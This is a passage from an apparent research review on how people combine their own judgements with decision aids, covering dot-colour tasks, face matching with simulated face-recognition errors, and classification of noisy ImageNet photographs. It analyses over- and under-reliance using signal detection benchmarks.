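| Contingent criterion, best settings | 3.03 | 93.5% |
| Best decides | 2.95 | 93.0% |
| Probability matching | 2.80 | 91.9% |
| Either one | 2.73 | 85.2% |
| Coin flip | 2.09 | 85.2% |

The either-one rule and the coin flip produce the same number of right answers but very different values of d′, because the either-one rule is heavily biased towards "orange" and d′ does not take such bias into account. The either-one rule's place in the ranking also depends on the person's skill. For most volunteers in the dot experiments, it came out slightly above best decides.

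The ideal team is about two percentage points more accurate than the aid alone. With a yes/no aid, the gain is at most half a point. To achieve it, the person in the example would set her criterion at −1.72 after "orange" and +1.72 after "blue". She would then overrule 0.7% of the aid's right suggestions and 16.5% of its wrong ones, so even when using the aid as well as possible, she would follow about five in six of its wrong suggestions.

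### How far volunteers fell short

The aid raised volunteers' d′ by 0.48, 0.55 and 0.58 in the three experiments. In the pooled results, most of the benchmarks were much higher than the scores volunteers achieved.

| Way of combining | Predicted d′ minus volunteers' actual d′ |
|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | +0.92 |
| Contingent criterion, best settings | +0.69 |
| Either one | +0.46 |
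| Best decides | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | −0.27 |

Volunteers' performance therefore lay between the two least efficient benchmarks, and closer to probability matching. This was true in each experiment separately. Ratings did not help. The gain was slightly larger in the experiment without them, though chance could easily explain the difference. The points made little difference either.

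It is surprising that volunteers did not use the ratings, because they did not need any statistics to benefit from them. Bartlett and McCarley suggest simply following the aid when its rating is high and relying on one's own judgement otherwise. We can calculate how well this would have worked from the way they built the simulation. About 14% of ratings would fall below 0.5, and those trials would include two thirds of the aid's errors. A person with a d′ of 2, roughly what volunteers managed unaided, would be right about 95.6% of the time by judging only those images and copying the aid on the rest. Bartlett and McCarley think volunteers may have ignored the ratings to save effort, but they did not test this.

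*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for such ratings. It uses signal detection theory to show that a less accurate AI can help a person more than a more accurate one if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. This only works if people take the confidence into account, which the volunteers apparently did not do.

People can combine graded evidence well in some circumstances. *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making* (Sorkin, 2002) describes experiments in which a person looked at a noisy display and received estimates from between 3 and 17 simulated team members. People gave close to ideal weights to their own and the others' estimates. Sorkin measured efficiency as the square of the ratio of actual to ideal d′, and teams of real people scored 0.8 or more in some conditions. The average hit and false alarm rates in the first dot experiment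 imply an efficiency of only about 0.5.

It is unclear why aids fare worse. Sorkin's participants saw the estimates as graphics, while the dot volunteers saw a number, but this difference may not be the reason. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley varied how the aid displayed its judgements and found that this did not change how much people depended on it.

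### Why a score does not reveal a strategy

Volunteers scored about as well as probability matching predicts, but this does not show that they followed the aid in 93% of disagreements. The person in the worked example could reach the same d′ as a probability matcher, 2.80, by setting her criterion at −0.97 and +0.97, a little over half the ideal shift. She would overrule the aid when the image looked clearly blue or clearly orange to her, whereas a probability matcher would overrule it at random.

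Bartlett and McCarley checked for this by measuring volunteers' criteria separately after each kind of suggestion. Volunteers leaned towards whatever the aid suggested, but far less than probability matching predicts. In the pooled data, none of the seven models matched both the volunteers' sensitivity and their criteria.

Bartlett and McCarley then fitted two more flexible models: a contingent criterion model, in which people could shift their criteria by any amount, and a deference model, in which each person deferred to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements that could differ from person to person. The two fitted almost equally well, but the deference model had to spread people's rates of deferring evenly between never and always. They thought it unlikely that people have no common tendency, so they tentatively preferred the contingent criterion model. In that model, volunteers shifted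 their criteria to −0.54 and +0.60 on average, while the best settings were −1.19 and +1.19.

If people shift their criterion, they should overrule the aid mainly when their own evidence is strong. If they defer at a fixed rate, they should overrule it equally often whatever they see. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, compared these two accounts at two levels of difficulty, using numerical readings instead of dots. A mixture fitted best, in which people sometimes shift their criterion too little and sometimes just defer. If that is right, no single piece of advice, such as "trust the aid more when you are unsure", would correct both errors.

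### What the benchmarks assume

All seven benchmarks assume that a person's own sensitivity is the same with the aid as without it. People may look less carefully when they have a suggestion, especially if it comes first, as it did here. Sorkin found that members of human teams put slightly less effort into their own judgements as the team grew. If the dot volunteers did the same, part of their shortfall came from looking less carefully rather than from combining the two judgements badly. The experiments cannot separate these explanations.

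Like d′, the weighting formulas also assume normal curves of equal spread. Bartlett and McCarley built the aid to fit this assumption but could only assume that people fit it too. To achieve the ideal score, a person would also have to know their own reliability and the aid's. The instructions gave the aid's reliability, but volunteers had to estimate their own from the feedback. This probably matters little, because uniform weighting, which requires no such knowledge, comes close to the ideal.

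The most consequential assumption is independence. In the dot task it holds by design, because the computer drew the aid's evidence without reference to anything in the image except its dominant colour. A real classifier examines the same picture as its user, and both may struggle with the same blur or shadow. Sorkin gives an equation for the ideal team that allows for this. For one person and one aid it becomes

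d′ = √[(d′person² + d′aid² − 2ρ × d′person × d′aid) ÷ (1 − ρ²)]

where ρ is the correlation between their evidence among images of the same kind. In the worked example, the ideal d′ falls from 3.31 with no correlation to 3.05 at a correlation of 0.25 and 2.95 at 0.5. At that point the person adds nothing to the aid. Uniform weighting does worse still, with a d′ of 2.57 at a correlation of 0.5, so averaging the two judgements would be worse than using the aid alone.

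Correlation between the person's and the aid's errors does not affect the performance predicted by the coin-flip or probability-matching rules, because their formulas use only each member's overall hit and false alarm rates. When errors overlap, ideal performance is therefore closer to that of these crude rules. A team that performs at the level of probability matching wastes a good deal of the aid's potential if the errors are independent, but much less if they overlap. Measuring how inefficiently people use a real classifier therefore requires knowing how far its errors overlap with theirs. Some experiments with noisy photographs have measured this overlap.

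### Better aids, harder tasks and baggage X-rays

The possible benefit also depends on how closely matched the person and the aid are. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the highest d′ that a person with a d′ of 1 could reach with a yes/no aid. It was about 1.3 with an equally sensitive aid, 1.08 with an aid at 0.5, and 2.06 with an aid at 2, which is barely more than that aid alone. A person who relied too heavily on the weak aid would do worse than without it, and one who relied too little on the strong aid would do worse than the aid alone. In the earlier experiments that Meyer and Kuchar reviewed, people gave useful aids too little weight and useless ones too much.

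This means people can look efficient simply because their aid is poor. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people aids that were right 60, 85 or 96% of the time. Only the two better aids improved their performance. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), Bartlett's doctoral thesis, explains that people came closer to the ideal as the aid got worse, but only because the ideal way to use a very poor aid is to ignore it. For the person in the worked example, perfect use of a yes/no aid that is right 60% of the time would raise accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1%.

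*Leaving money on the table* (2025) varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty among 127 participants. Participants fell short of the ideal in every condition. They fell furthest short when the aid could have helped them most, which was when it was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The formula for the best criterion may explain why. A person with a d′ of 1.5 should shift their criterion by 0.27 when the aid is right 60% of the time, but by 2.12 when it is right 96% of the time. If a harder task halves the person's d′, the ideal shift doubles. Anyone who shifts by about the same amount every time will therefore fall further short of the ideal as the aid improves or the task gets harder.

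Accuracy scores may miss time savings. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) used response times to measure people's efficiency as they sorted shapes into two categories. Correct suggestions generally did not change their efficiency, but aids helped when the task was difficult.

Judging dots is very artificial, and performance seems to be worse in a more natural task. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) asked people to look for knives in coloured X-ray images of bags, with a yes/no aid that was right 93% of the time. Across three experiments, the researchers varied whether the suggestion came before or after the image, how certain people could be about the target they were looking for, and how common knives were. Performance was similar throughout. It came closest to the coin flip, the least efficient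 benchmark, and was lower than in the dot task with an equally reliable aid. One possible reason is that people who never look at the part of the bag containing a knife may feel sure the bag is safe, even though they have little evidence either way.

The participants in that experiment may not have been typical of professional bag screeners. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* compared certified screeners with novices. The aid improved detection among novices but not among certified screeners, who were already much better, although the difference between the two groups' gains narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The screeners may have neglected useful advice, or the aid may have been too weak to add much to what they had already seen. Their detection scores alone cannot show which explanation is correct, because screeners could fail to improve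 either by making very poor use of a highly sensitive aid or by making nearly the best possible use of a poor one.

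## Matching faces: simulated errors, control groups and rare mismatches

In a face-matching task, people look at two photographs and decide whether they show the same person (a match) or different people (a mismatch). This is difficult with strangers' faces. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, put the error rate at up to 20%, even for high-quality photographs taken in uniform lighting.

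The aids in these experiments simulate face-recognition software, which already checks travellers at airport passport gates. The best software makes so few mistakes that researchers studying whether people would catch them usually have to invent some. The number of mistakes they add, and the pairs of faces they choose for them, affect what the results can show.

### Early experiments with inaccurate aids

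Fysh and Bindemann ran three experiments with 30 students each. The students judged 210 pairs of faces, of which only 15 were mismatches. A label beside each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved". The labels were right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and unresolved for 20%. The researchers told students in the first experiment to ignore the labels, and those in the second to check each pair carefully because some labels would be wrong.

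| Instruction and type of pair | Right answers with a right label | With "unresolved" | With a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels: matches | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels: mismatches | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check each pair: matches | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check each pair: mismatches | 70% | 69% | 48% |

The labels influenced students in both experiments, including those who tried to ignore them. In the third experiment, the researchers encouraged students to rely on the labels by giving feedback on the first 70 pairs and saving all the wrong labels for the last 70. In that last block, accuracy on matches was 25 percentage points lower with a wrong label than with a right one. The difference for mismatches was 39 points, but this figure is uncertain because each student saw only one mismatch with a wrong label in that block.

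The researchers rotated the labels between students, so the same pair had a correct label for some students and a wrong or unresolved one for others. Errors by the aid on harder pairs therefore cannot explain the differences in the table, as they might in the Fort Sill experiments.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, also rotated their labels, which were right only half the time. They analysed the answers of 343 volunteers, who judged 12 difficult pairs on paper. One group saw no labels. The others saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair, and were told that either a computer or another person had made the decision. When the label was "same person", volunteers called 72% of matches and 25% of mismatches the same person. When it was "different people", the rates were 66% and 17%. Both rates moved in the same direction, so the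 labels changed the volunteers' criterion and had little effect on their sensitivity.

It made no difference whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a person, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify a face (18%) than a computer's (8%).

These experiments show that a label can sway people, but they provide little evidence about whether people over-rely on accurate software. When Fysh and Bindemann's labels gave an answer, they were right 75% of the time, about as often as students were on unresolved pairs. Howard and colleagues' labels carried no information, so following them could not help. Their influence was also small. If volunteers had responded in the same way to labels that were right 95% of the time, about 77% of their answers would have been right, compared with 75% in the group without labels.

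Neither experiment measured how well the same people did without an aid, though Howard and colleagues' unlabelled group of 120 and Fysh and Bindemann's unresolved pairs partly substitute for that measurement. The researchers also didn't tell people how accurate the labels were. Rotating the labels makes the comparison fair but puts errors on pairs that real software would easily classify, and people may catch these errors more readily than the ones real software makes.

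### Five experiments with an "offline" control group

In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) addressed most of these problems in five online experiments. They divided 168 pairs of faces, half of them mismatches, into two equally difficult sets. Each participant judged one set without help, then the other in a second phase. Half the participants began with each set, so that any change between the phases could not come from one set being easier.

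In the second phase, participants with an aid saw "Computer says: same" or "Computer says: different" under each pair, while the control group always saw "Computer says: offline".

The control group showed that practice alone did not improve accuracy, and it also helped the researchers interpret a change in bias. In the first experiment, participants leaned towards "different" at the start and less so later. The average criterion fell from 0.36 to 0.20, and the shift was equal with and without an aid. Had everyone received an aid, the researchers might have concluded that it made people readier to accept two faces as the same.

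The aid seemed to help most with the hardest pairs, and the control group helped to explain why. When the aid was right, the correlation between a pair's accuracy in the first phase and its later improvement was −0.70. Part of this is a statistical effect, since pairs with unusually low scores in one sample of people tend to score higher in the next. The control group, which received no help, had a correlation of −0.36. The difference between the two correlations was significant, so the aid did help more with hard pairs, but by less than the −0.70 correlation alone would suggest.

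### Where to put the errors

Face-recognition software turns each of two photographs into a list of numbers, calculates how similar the lists are, and answers "same" if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Carragher and Hancock ran a real system on their photographs, and it classified all 168 pairs correctly. To simulate errors, they reversed its answers on the pairs whose similarity was closest to the threshold. If the system had been slightly worse, it would probably have got these pairs wrong first.

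People and the system tend to find some of the same pairs hard. The more similar the system rated two photographs of one person, the more often people recognised them as a match (a correlation of 0.56). When the photographs showed different people, higher similarity ratings went with lower human accuracy, but the correlation was weaker (−0.27). People therefore find it somewhat harder to catch a system error near the threshold than an error on a randomly chosen pair, especially when the system rejects a true match.

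In the first experiment, 1a, the aid was right on 82 of 84 pairs (97.6%), and participants knew this figure. The 53 participants with an aid raised their sensitivity (d′) from 1.67 to 2.34, while the 46 in the control group went from 1.59 to 1.64. The aid alone had a d′ of 3.96. The aided participants did slightly worse than the coin flip, the least efficient benchmark in the dot task, which would have given a d′ of about 2.42 if participants had favoured neither answer.

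The comparison is similar when measured by accuracy. The last column of the table shows the share of the gap between unaided accuracy and the aid's accuracy that participants closed in the second phase. Participants who flipped a coin whenever they disagreed with the aid would close half the gap on average.

| Experiment | Participants alone | With the aid | Aid alone | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
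| 1a: "same" or "different" | 75.5% | 83.5% | 97.6% | 36% |
| 1b: with a similarity value | 76.2% | 86.6% | 97.6% | 49% |
| 2a: accuracy disclosed | 76.6% | 84.0% | 92.9% | 46% |
| 2b: accuracy hidden | 74.3% | 81.2% | 92.9% | 37% |
| 3: errors on easy pairs | 75.3% | 82.9% | 90.5% | 50% |
| 3: errors on hard pairs | 76.5% | 83.1% | 90.5% | 47% |

No group did appreciably better than a coin flip. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) mention a later re-analysis of the same data that reached a similar conclusion, that participants' scores fitted some of the least efficient models of teamwork.

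Most of the loss in experiment 1a came from under-reliance, the rejection of correct suggestions. Participants with an aid each gave about 14 wrong answers in the second phase. The aid was wrong on only two pairs, so at least 12 of those answers contradicted a correct suggestion, even though participants knew the aid was almost always right.

Participants also followed some wrong suggestions. On the pairs the aid got wrong, their accuracy fell by 5 points for matches and 15 for mismatches, or by 10 and 12 points relative to the control group. These figures come from only four pairs of faces, two in each set. As in the dot task, participants gave no first answer on aided trials, so a switching rate can't be calculated.

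### What changed when the aid gave more information

In experiment 1b, the aid also gave a similarity value, such as 0.75, with 0.50 as the threshold. The two pairs it got wrong had values of 0.45 and 0.55, closer to the threshold than any pair it got right. Someone who copied the aid on all the other pairs would have made at most two errors. Participants could not know exactly which values were unreliable, but they knew the threshold and could have guessed that values close to it were less reliable. They scored higher than participants in experiment 1a, but not significantly. The volunteers in the dot task likewise gained little or nothing from the aid's ratings.

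Experiments 2a and 2b compared an aid that was right 92.9% of the time with one that was right 54.8% of the time. Participants in 2a knew the aid's accuracy, while those in 2b knew only that it would be right on "most" trials. Hiding the exact figure made no significant difference, though with around 50 people in each group the researchers could have missed a small one.

More surprisingly, the poor aid did no measurable harm in either experiment. Accuracy went from 73.9% to 73.6% when participants knew how poor the aid was and from 76.0% to 75.0% when they did not. If they had flipped a coin each time they disagreed with the aid, accuracy would have fallen to about 65%. Participants must either have largely disregarded the poor aid or have been fairly good at spotting its errors, even though they received no feedback.

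Carragher and Hancock suggest that people may notice when an aid errs on pairs that they themselves find easy. People could also have judged the aid by how often it agreed with them, as Pescetelli and Yeung's participants seem to have done. If their errors were independent of the aid's, someone who is right on 76% of pairs would agree with the good aid on about 72% and with the poor one on about 53%.

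Experiment 3 varied which face pairs the aid got wrong while keeping its accuracy at 90.5%. For one group, the aid erred on the eight easiest pairs, which earlier participants had judged correctly about 96% of the time. For another, it erred on the eight hardest, which earlier participants had judged correctly about 45% of the time. Carragher and Hancock expected the first group to outperform its aid by correcting obvious mistakes. A participant who followed the aid whenever it was right, and did as well as unaided people on the pairs it got wrong, would have scored over 99% in the first group and about 95% in the second.

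Both groups scored 83%. The wrong suggestions lowered accuracy even on the easy pairs, though by less than on the hard ones. But people in both groups averaged about 14 mistakes, and only eight of the aid's suggestions were wrong, so on average at least six of each person's mistakes involved rejecting a correct suggestion. Making an aid's errors easy to spot is of limited use when people so often reject its correct suggestions.

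### A first answer on every pair

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, recorded the initial, unaided answers that were missing from the earlier experiments. They asked 129 people to judge 78 pairs, half of them mismatches. The faces disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants then gave a first answer, marked it as "definitely", "probably" or "guess", saw the aid's suggestion, and gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. The aid was right on 72 of the 78 pairs, or 92.3%, and participants knew this figure.

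Accuracy rose from 65.3% for first answers to 78.9% for final ones. Hua and colleagues do not report what share of right and wrong corrections participants accepted, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Participants changed 1,513 answers on pairs where the aid was right and 138 on pairs where it was wrong. The remaining steps are approximate:

- Participants gave 10,062 first answers, of which about 3,490 were wrong.
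- On the pairs the aid got wrong, accuracy fell by roughly 40% of its initial level. If 138 changes account for that fall, about 345 of the 774 first answers on these pairs were right and about 430 were wrong.
- That leaves about 3,060 wrong first answers on pairs where the aid was right.

Participants accepted about 49% of the aid's corrections when it was right (1,513 of 3,060) and about 40% when it was wrong (138 of 345). They were only slightly better than chance at telling which corrections to accept. The aid was right in about nine out of ten disagreements, so accepting every correction would have gained them far more correct answers than it lost.

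The estimate also suggests that the aid's errors were hard to catch. Participants' first answers were right on about 45% of the pairs the aid got wrong, compared with about 67% of the others. As in the earlier experiments, the researchers had created these errors by reversing a real system's answers on pairs near its threshold.

Participants changed their answers more often when they were less confident in them. When the aid was right, they switched on 30% of pairs after a "guess", 16% after "probably" and 7% after "definitely". These percentages include pairs on which the first answer already agreed with the aid. On pairs where the aid correctly contradicted the first answer, the rates were roughly 70%, 45% and 30%.

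### Time pressure or more mistakes to correct

Participants changed more answers when they had less time to look, which the paper's title refers to. The table adds first-answer accuracy, calculated from the reported averages, and the share of the gap between that and the aid's accuracy that participants closed.

| Viewing time | First answers right | Final answers right | Answers changed, of all pairs | Gap closed |
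|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% | 50% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% | 51% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% | 49% |

The last column hardly changes. People who saw the faces for two seconds made more mistakes, which, as Hua and colleagues acknowledge, gave them more opportunities to change their answers. They seem to have accepted the aid's corrections about as readily as people who had ten seconds. The paper's title is accurate if reliance means changes per pair, but there is little sign that time pressure made people more willing to follow the aid when they disagreed with it.

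This was the researchers' second attempt. The first used an easier set of faces, and its results followed the expected pattern but were not statistically significant, despite a large sample. They suspected a ceiling effect, in which people do so well alone that an aid has little room to help, so they chose a harder test and registered their predictions again before collecting data. Changing the test was reasonable, and they reported the failed version openly, but the evidence for an effect of viewing time comes only from difficult pairs. The effect was also small, as the aid raised accuracy by 14.8 points with two seconds of viewing and 12.2 with ten.

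The experiment provides even less evidence about over-reliance under time pressure. Each participant saw six wrong suggestions, two at each viewing time. Accuracy on those pairs fell by 44%, 45% and 31% of its initial level at 2, 5 and 10 seconds. The difference between the fall at 10 seconds and the falls at the shorter times amounts to about 15 answers across all 129 participants and was not statistically significant. More wrong suggestions would have given a clearer result but would also have made the aid less accurate, unless the researchers had added many more pairs.

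Participants could not look at the faces again after seeing the suggestion. Someone checking a passport usually can, and might notice a detail that shows whether the faces match. One advantage of removing the faces was that participants could not improve their final answers by looking for longer. There was still no second-look control, so some participants might have changed their answers even without a suggestion.

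Other kinds of difficulty can also make an aid more influential. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that software's decisions swayed people more when the faces were masked, which makes matching harder.

### When mismatches are rare

In most face-matching experiments, half of the pairs are mismatches, whereas at a border nearly everyone is carrying their own passport. The rate of mismatches affects both how people answer and how much they should rely on the aid.

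Suppose that one traveller in 1,000 is an impostor, and that software wrongly accepts 0.1% of impostors and wrongly rejects 5% of genuine travellers. The error rates are the upper limits Carragher and Hancock cite from the European border agency's requirements, but the share of impostors is invented. Out of 100,000 travellers, the software would reject almost all of the 100 impostors, along with about 5,000 genuine travellers, so only about 2% of its "different" decisions would be right. In an experiment where half the pairs were mismatches, about 95% of those decisions would be right. A person who overruled most of them would be relying on the software too little in the experiment, but would usually be right to overrule it at the border.

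People also miss a larger share of mismatches when mismatches are rare. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people without an aid missed nearly half of the mismatches when 10% of pairs were mismatched, and a quarter when 50% were. Signal detection theory predicts a similar effect, because people who seldom see a mismatch have good reason to require more evidence before reporting one.

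Mueller and colleagues built a test with 160 pairs of male faces, of which 16 were mismatches. The mix of ethnicities followed London's census, and the participants were Londoners. The aid was a real system that classified every pair correctly, and the researchers added no errors. They told participants that the system had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier tests and that about 10% of pairs would be mismatches. Participants rated each pair from "definitely different" to "definitely same", then rated the same pair again with the aid's output shown. In one experiment, 54 people saw a similarity score between 0 and 1. In the next, 56 people saw only "match" or "mismatch".

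The aid helped about equally with either display. People still did worse on mismatches than on matches, and nobody reached the 100% they would have scored by always copying the aid. Since every suggestion was right, any answer that contradicted one was under-reliance. Over-reliance can be measured only when the aid makes errors, so this design complements the earlier experiments with simulated errors but cannot replace them.

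Someone who answered "same" every time would be right on 90% of these pairs and miss every impostor, so Mueller and colleagues measured sensitivity and criterion separately. The two groups had almost the same sensitivity, but those who saw only "match" or "mismatch" leaned further towards "same" and so missed more mismatches. Their confidence also rose by about the same amount whatever the system's score, while people who saw the score adjusted their confidence less when it was close to the threshold. The researchers therefore recommend always showing the score.

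The paper attributes this bias to the plain "match" or "mismatch" display, but a third experiment, in which 111 people judged the same pairs without any aid, suggests a different explanation. Their criterion did not differ significantly from that of people who saw the plain display, while people who saw scores leaned significantly less towards "same". The rarity of mismatches may therefore have produced the bias by itself, and the scores may have reduced it. Neither explanation is secure, because the researchers ran the experiments one after another instead of assigning people to them at random. The unaided people had also rated the similarity of every pair beforehand, so they were not an ideal control group.

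These criteria came from first answers, which participants gave before seeing the aid's output for that pair. The groups differed at that stage because the suggestions for earlier pairs had already affected them. In the group with the plain display, the leaning towards "same" was visible within the first 40 pairs. As in Green and Chen's experiment, first answers were not equivalent to answers from people who had never used the aid. Seeing each pair twice may also explain part of the rise from first to final answers, since nobody took a second look without advice.

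### Trust and skill

Some people use an aid much better than others. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, tested whether trust explains this. They had 160 people judge 40 pairs of faces alone and 40 with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Average accuracy rose from 82.2% alone to 91.3% with the aid, and a few participants scored 100% by accepting every right suggestion and correcting both wrong ones.

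This group closed about 71% of the gap between its unaided accuracy and the aid's, more than any group in Carragher and Hancock's experiments. The faces were easier to match, and participants first saw three examples in which the aid was right twice and wrong once. Either difference could have helped, but the experiment was not designed to test their effects. It also had no control group to measure improvement from practice alone, though the earlier control groups hardly improved.

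Before using the aid, participants rated their trust in it and their confidence in themselves from 0 to 10. They tended to gain more from the aid the more their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, but the correlation was moderate (0.32). The 30 people who said they did not trust the aid gained a median of 6.25 points, compared with 10 for the rest. Self-confidence was not significantly correlated with how well people did without the aid.

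Participants seem to have expected to under-rely on the aid. They knew it was right 95% of the time, yet on average they predicted that they would score 81.5% with its help. Only 12 of the 160 thought they would do better than the aid.

Mueller and colleagues, by contrast, found no relationship between trust and performance. They asked about trust only after the task, and they asked about trust in AI generally, which may be a poor predictor of how someone will treat a particular system.

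Studies disagree on whether people who are better at matching faces also make better use of an aid. Carragher and Hancock found no significant relationship between unaided ability and improvement. Better performers gained a larger share of the improvement available to them in Mueller and colleagues' experiment (a correlation of 0.37), but a smaller share in Carragher and colleagues' experiment (−0.24). The accuracy of the aid might explain part of this disagreement. An error-free aid can correct all of a skilled person's mistakes, but someone who is already right 95% of the time cannot improve by copying an aid that is also right 95% of the time.

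Trusting an aid helps only if the aid is reliable. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) studied a related task, in which 295 people judged whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated. Each face came with guidance that was right half the time and was presented as coming from either AI or people. Among participants given AI guidance, those with more positive attitudes towards AI did worse at the task. The stated source of the guidance made no significant difference to accuracy or to how often people agreed with it, much as Howard and colleagues had found with identity labels.

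Participants in Pearson and colleagues' study agreed with the guidance on 30.3 of 40 faces when it was right and 17.3 of 40 when it was wrong. The researchers conclude that participants used the guidance strategically, but people who ignored it would also agree with it more often when it was right, because they can tell many of the faces apart themselves. The study had no unaided group and took its baseline accuracy of 67% from an earlier study. At that accuracy, someone who ignored the guidance would agree with it on 26.8 faces when it was right and 13.2 when it was wrong. Compared with that, the guidance added 3.5 agreements when it was right and 4.1 when it was wrong, so participants showed no sign of knowing when to follow it.

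The choice of baseline affects the result. In the earlier study, people had been right about 72% of the time on the faces that Pearson and colleagues selected. Against that baseline, correct guidance added 1.5 agreements and incorrect guidance added 6.1, which would mean the guidance did real harm. An unaided control group judging the same 80 faces would have shown which baseline to use.

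## Classifying noisy photographs: when people and machines make different mistakes

In the dot and face experiments, the experimenters or a random draw determined which images, if any, the aid got wrong. A working classifier makes its own mistakes, and how much it can help depends on whether its user gets the same images wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured this overlap with photographs of everyday objects and animals.

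### Sixteen categories and several levels of noise

Steyvers and colleagues took 1,200 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection used to train and test image classifiers, divided evenly among 16 categories such as bear, bicycle, oven and truck. They then added phase noise. Any photograph is a sum of wave patterns, from broad to very fine, and phase noise shifts each pattern by a random amount up to a set limit. As the limit rises, edges stop lining up and the object becomes hard to make out. The researchers altered each photograph at four limits, from 80 to 125 degrees, which produced 4,800 images.

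The researchers asked 145 people to classify 200 images each and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five classifiers processed the same images and gave a probability for every category. The researchers retrained the classifiers on noisy images for different lengths of time, so that some versions were worse than people and others better.

*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) compared people's answers with those of the classifier VGG-19. The last column of the table shows how often the result was correct when a formula combined one person's answer with the classifier's probabilities.

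| Noise limit | People alone | Classifier alone | Combined by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 degrees | 90.0% | 88.9% | 94.0% |
| 95 degrees | 85.9% | 87.4% | 92.1% |
| 110 degrees | 77.0% | 84.5% | 88.4% |
| 125 degrees | 60.2% | 77.9% | 80.4% |

From the lowest to the highest noise level, people's error rate rose from 10% to 40%, while the classifier's rose from 11% to 22%. The classifier's error rate probably rose less because it had been trained on noisy images. Adding noise therefore makes the task harder and also changes which of the two is more accurate.

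With 16 categories, as with von Felten and colleagues' three diagnoses, a person and an aid can disagree and both be wrong. The person may also change to a third answer after seeing the suggestion, so a switching rate that counts every changed answer can differ from one that counts only changes to the aid's answer. Even a change to the aid's answer may replace one mistake with another. Agreement is more informative than in a two-category task, because two random guesses match one time in 16 instead of half the time.

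### Gains from making different mistakes

At the lowest level of noise, people were wrong on 10.0% of images and VGG-19 on 11.1%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about 1.1% of images (0.100 × 0.111), and someone who always knew which to believe would be right on the other 98.9%. If VGG-19 were also wrong on every image that people got wrong, that person would be right on 90.0%, no better than people alone.

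It isn't always clear whether to trust the person or the classifier on a given image, so Kerrigan and colleagues use a formula that combines their answers. For each category, it multiplies the classifier's probability by how often people give the answer this person gave when that category is correct. In one example, a person mistook a bear for a dog, while the classifier gave "bear" a probability of 78% after a correction for overconfidence. Including the person's answer lowered that probability to 74%, so "bear" remained the formula's answer.

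At the lowest level of noise, the formula was wrong on 6.0% of images, 40% fewer errors than people made alone. The combination was more accurate than both the person and the classifier, which is called complementary performance. At the highest level of noise, the combination was more accurate than the classifier by less than three percentage points. People were much less accurate than the classifier at that level, and the two sets of errors overlapped more.

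Because two people can also do better together than one, Steyvers and colleagues asked when a person paired with a classifier does better than both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers. The mixed pair does better if its members are about equally accurate and their evidence is sufficiently independent. In one set of results, the correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers. By Sorkin's equation for correlated evidence, two equally sensitive judges could raise their d′ by about 20% at a correlation of 0.4, but by only 8% at 0.7.

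For a pairing to help, its two members could not differ much in accuracy. A person paired with AlexNet, a weak classifier, did not always beat two people. But a classifier only somewhat less accurate than a person could be a more useful partner than a second person.

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that a good aid should be accurate and as independent as possible of its user's judgement. But users may not recognise such an aid as good. Pescetelli and Yeung found that people who get no feedback tend to judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them.

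### Letting people do the combining

The people in these analyses never saw the classifiers' answers. The results show how well a formula can combine their judgements with those answers, and people who see the advice may do much worse than the formula.

In a 2022 experiment, *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers had people themselves combine their judgments with a classifier's. In alternating blocks, 132 people classified 256 photographs, 192 with the classifier's help and 64 without. The photographs had eight levels of noise, from none to 170 degrees. On aided trials, a grid beside the photograph showed the 16 categories, with darker green for those the classifier rated more probable. Participants saw the right answer after every trial. Each worked with one of three versions of the classifier, VGG-19.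 On average, one version performed worse than people, one about as well and one better.

All three versions of the classifier made people more accurate. With help from the weakest, they were more accurate than the classifier alone. With the other two, their accuracy was close to the classifier's.

The researchers conclude that participants showed no automation bias, but their test was weak. They defined automation bias as always choosing the classifier's top answer, and tested for it by checking whether participants' accuracy differed from the classifier's. Someone who accepted nine out of ten wrong suggestions could still have been judged free of automation bias.

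A second comparison provides better evidence. The researchers calculated how often at least one of the two, the unaided person or the classifier, would be right, and aided participants came close to that score. Few strategies for combining two answers could do better. However, people are nearly always right about undistorted photographs, so almost any sensible strategy would score well on those.

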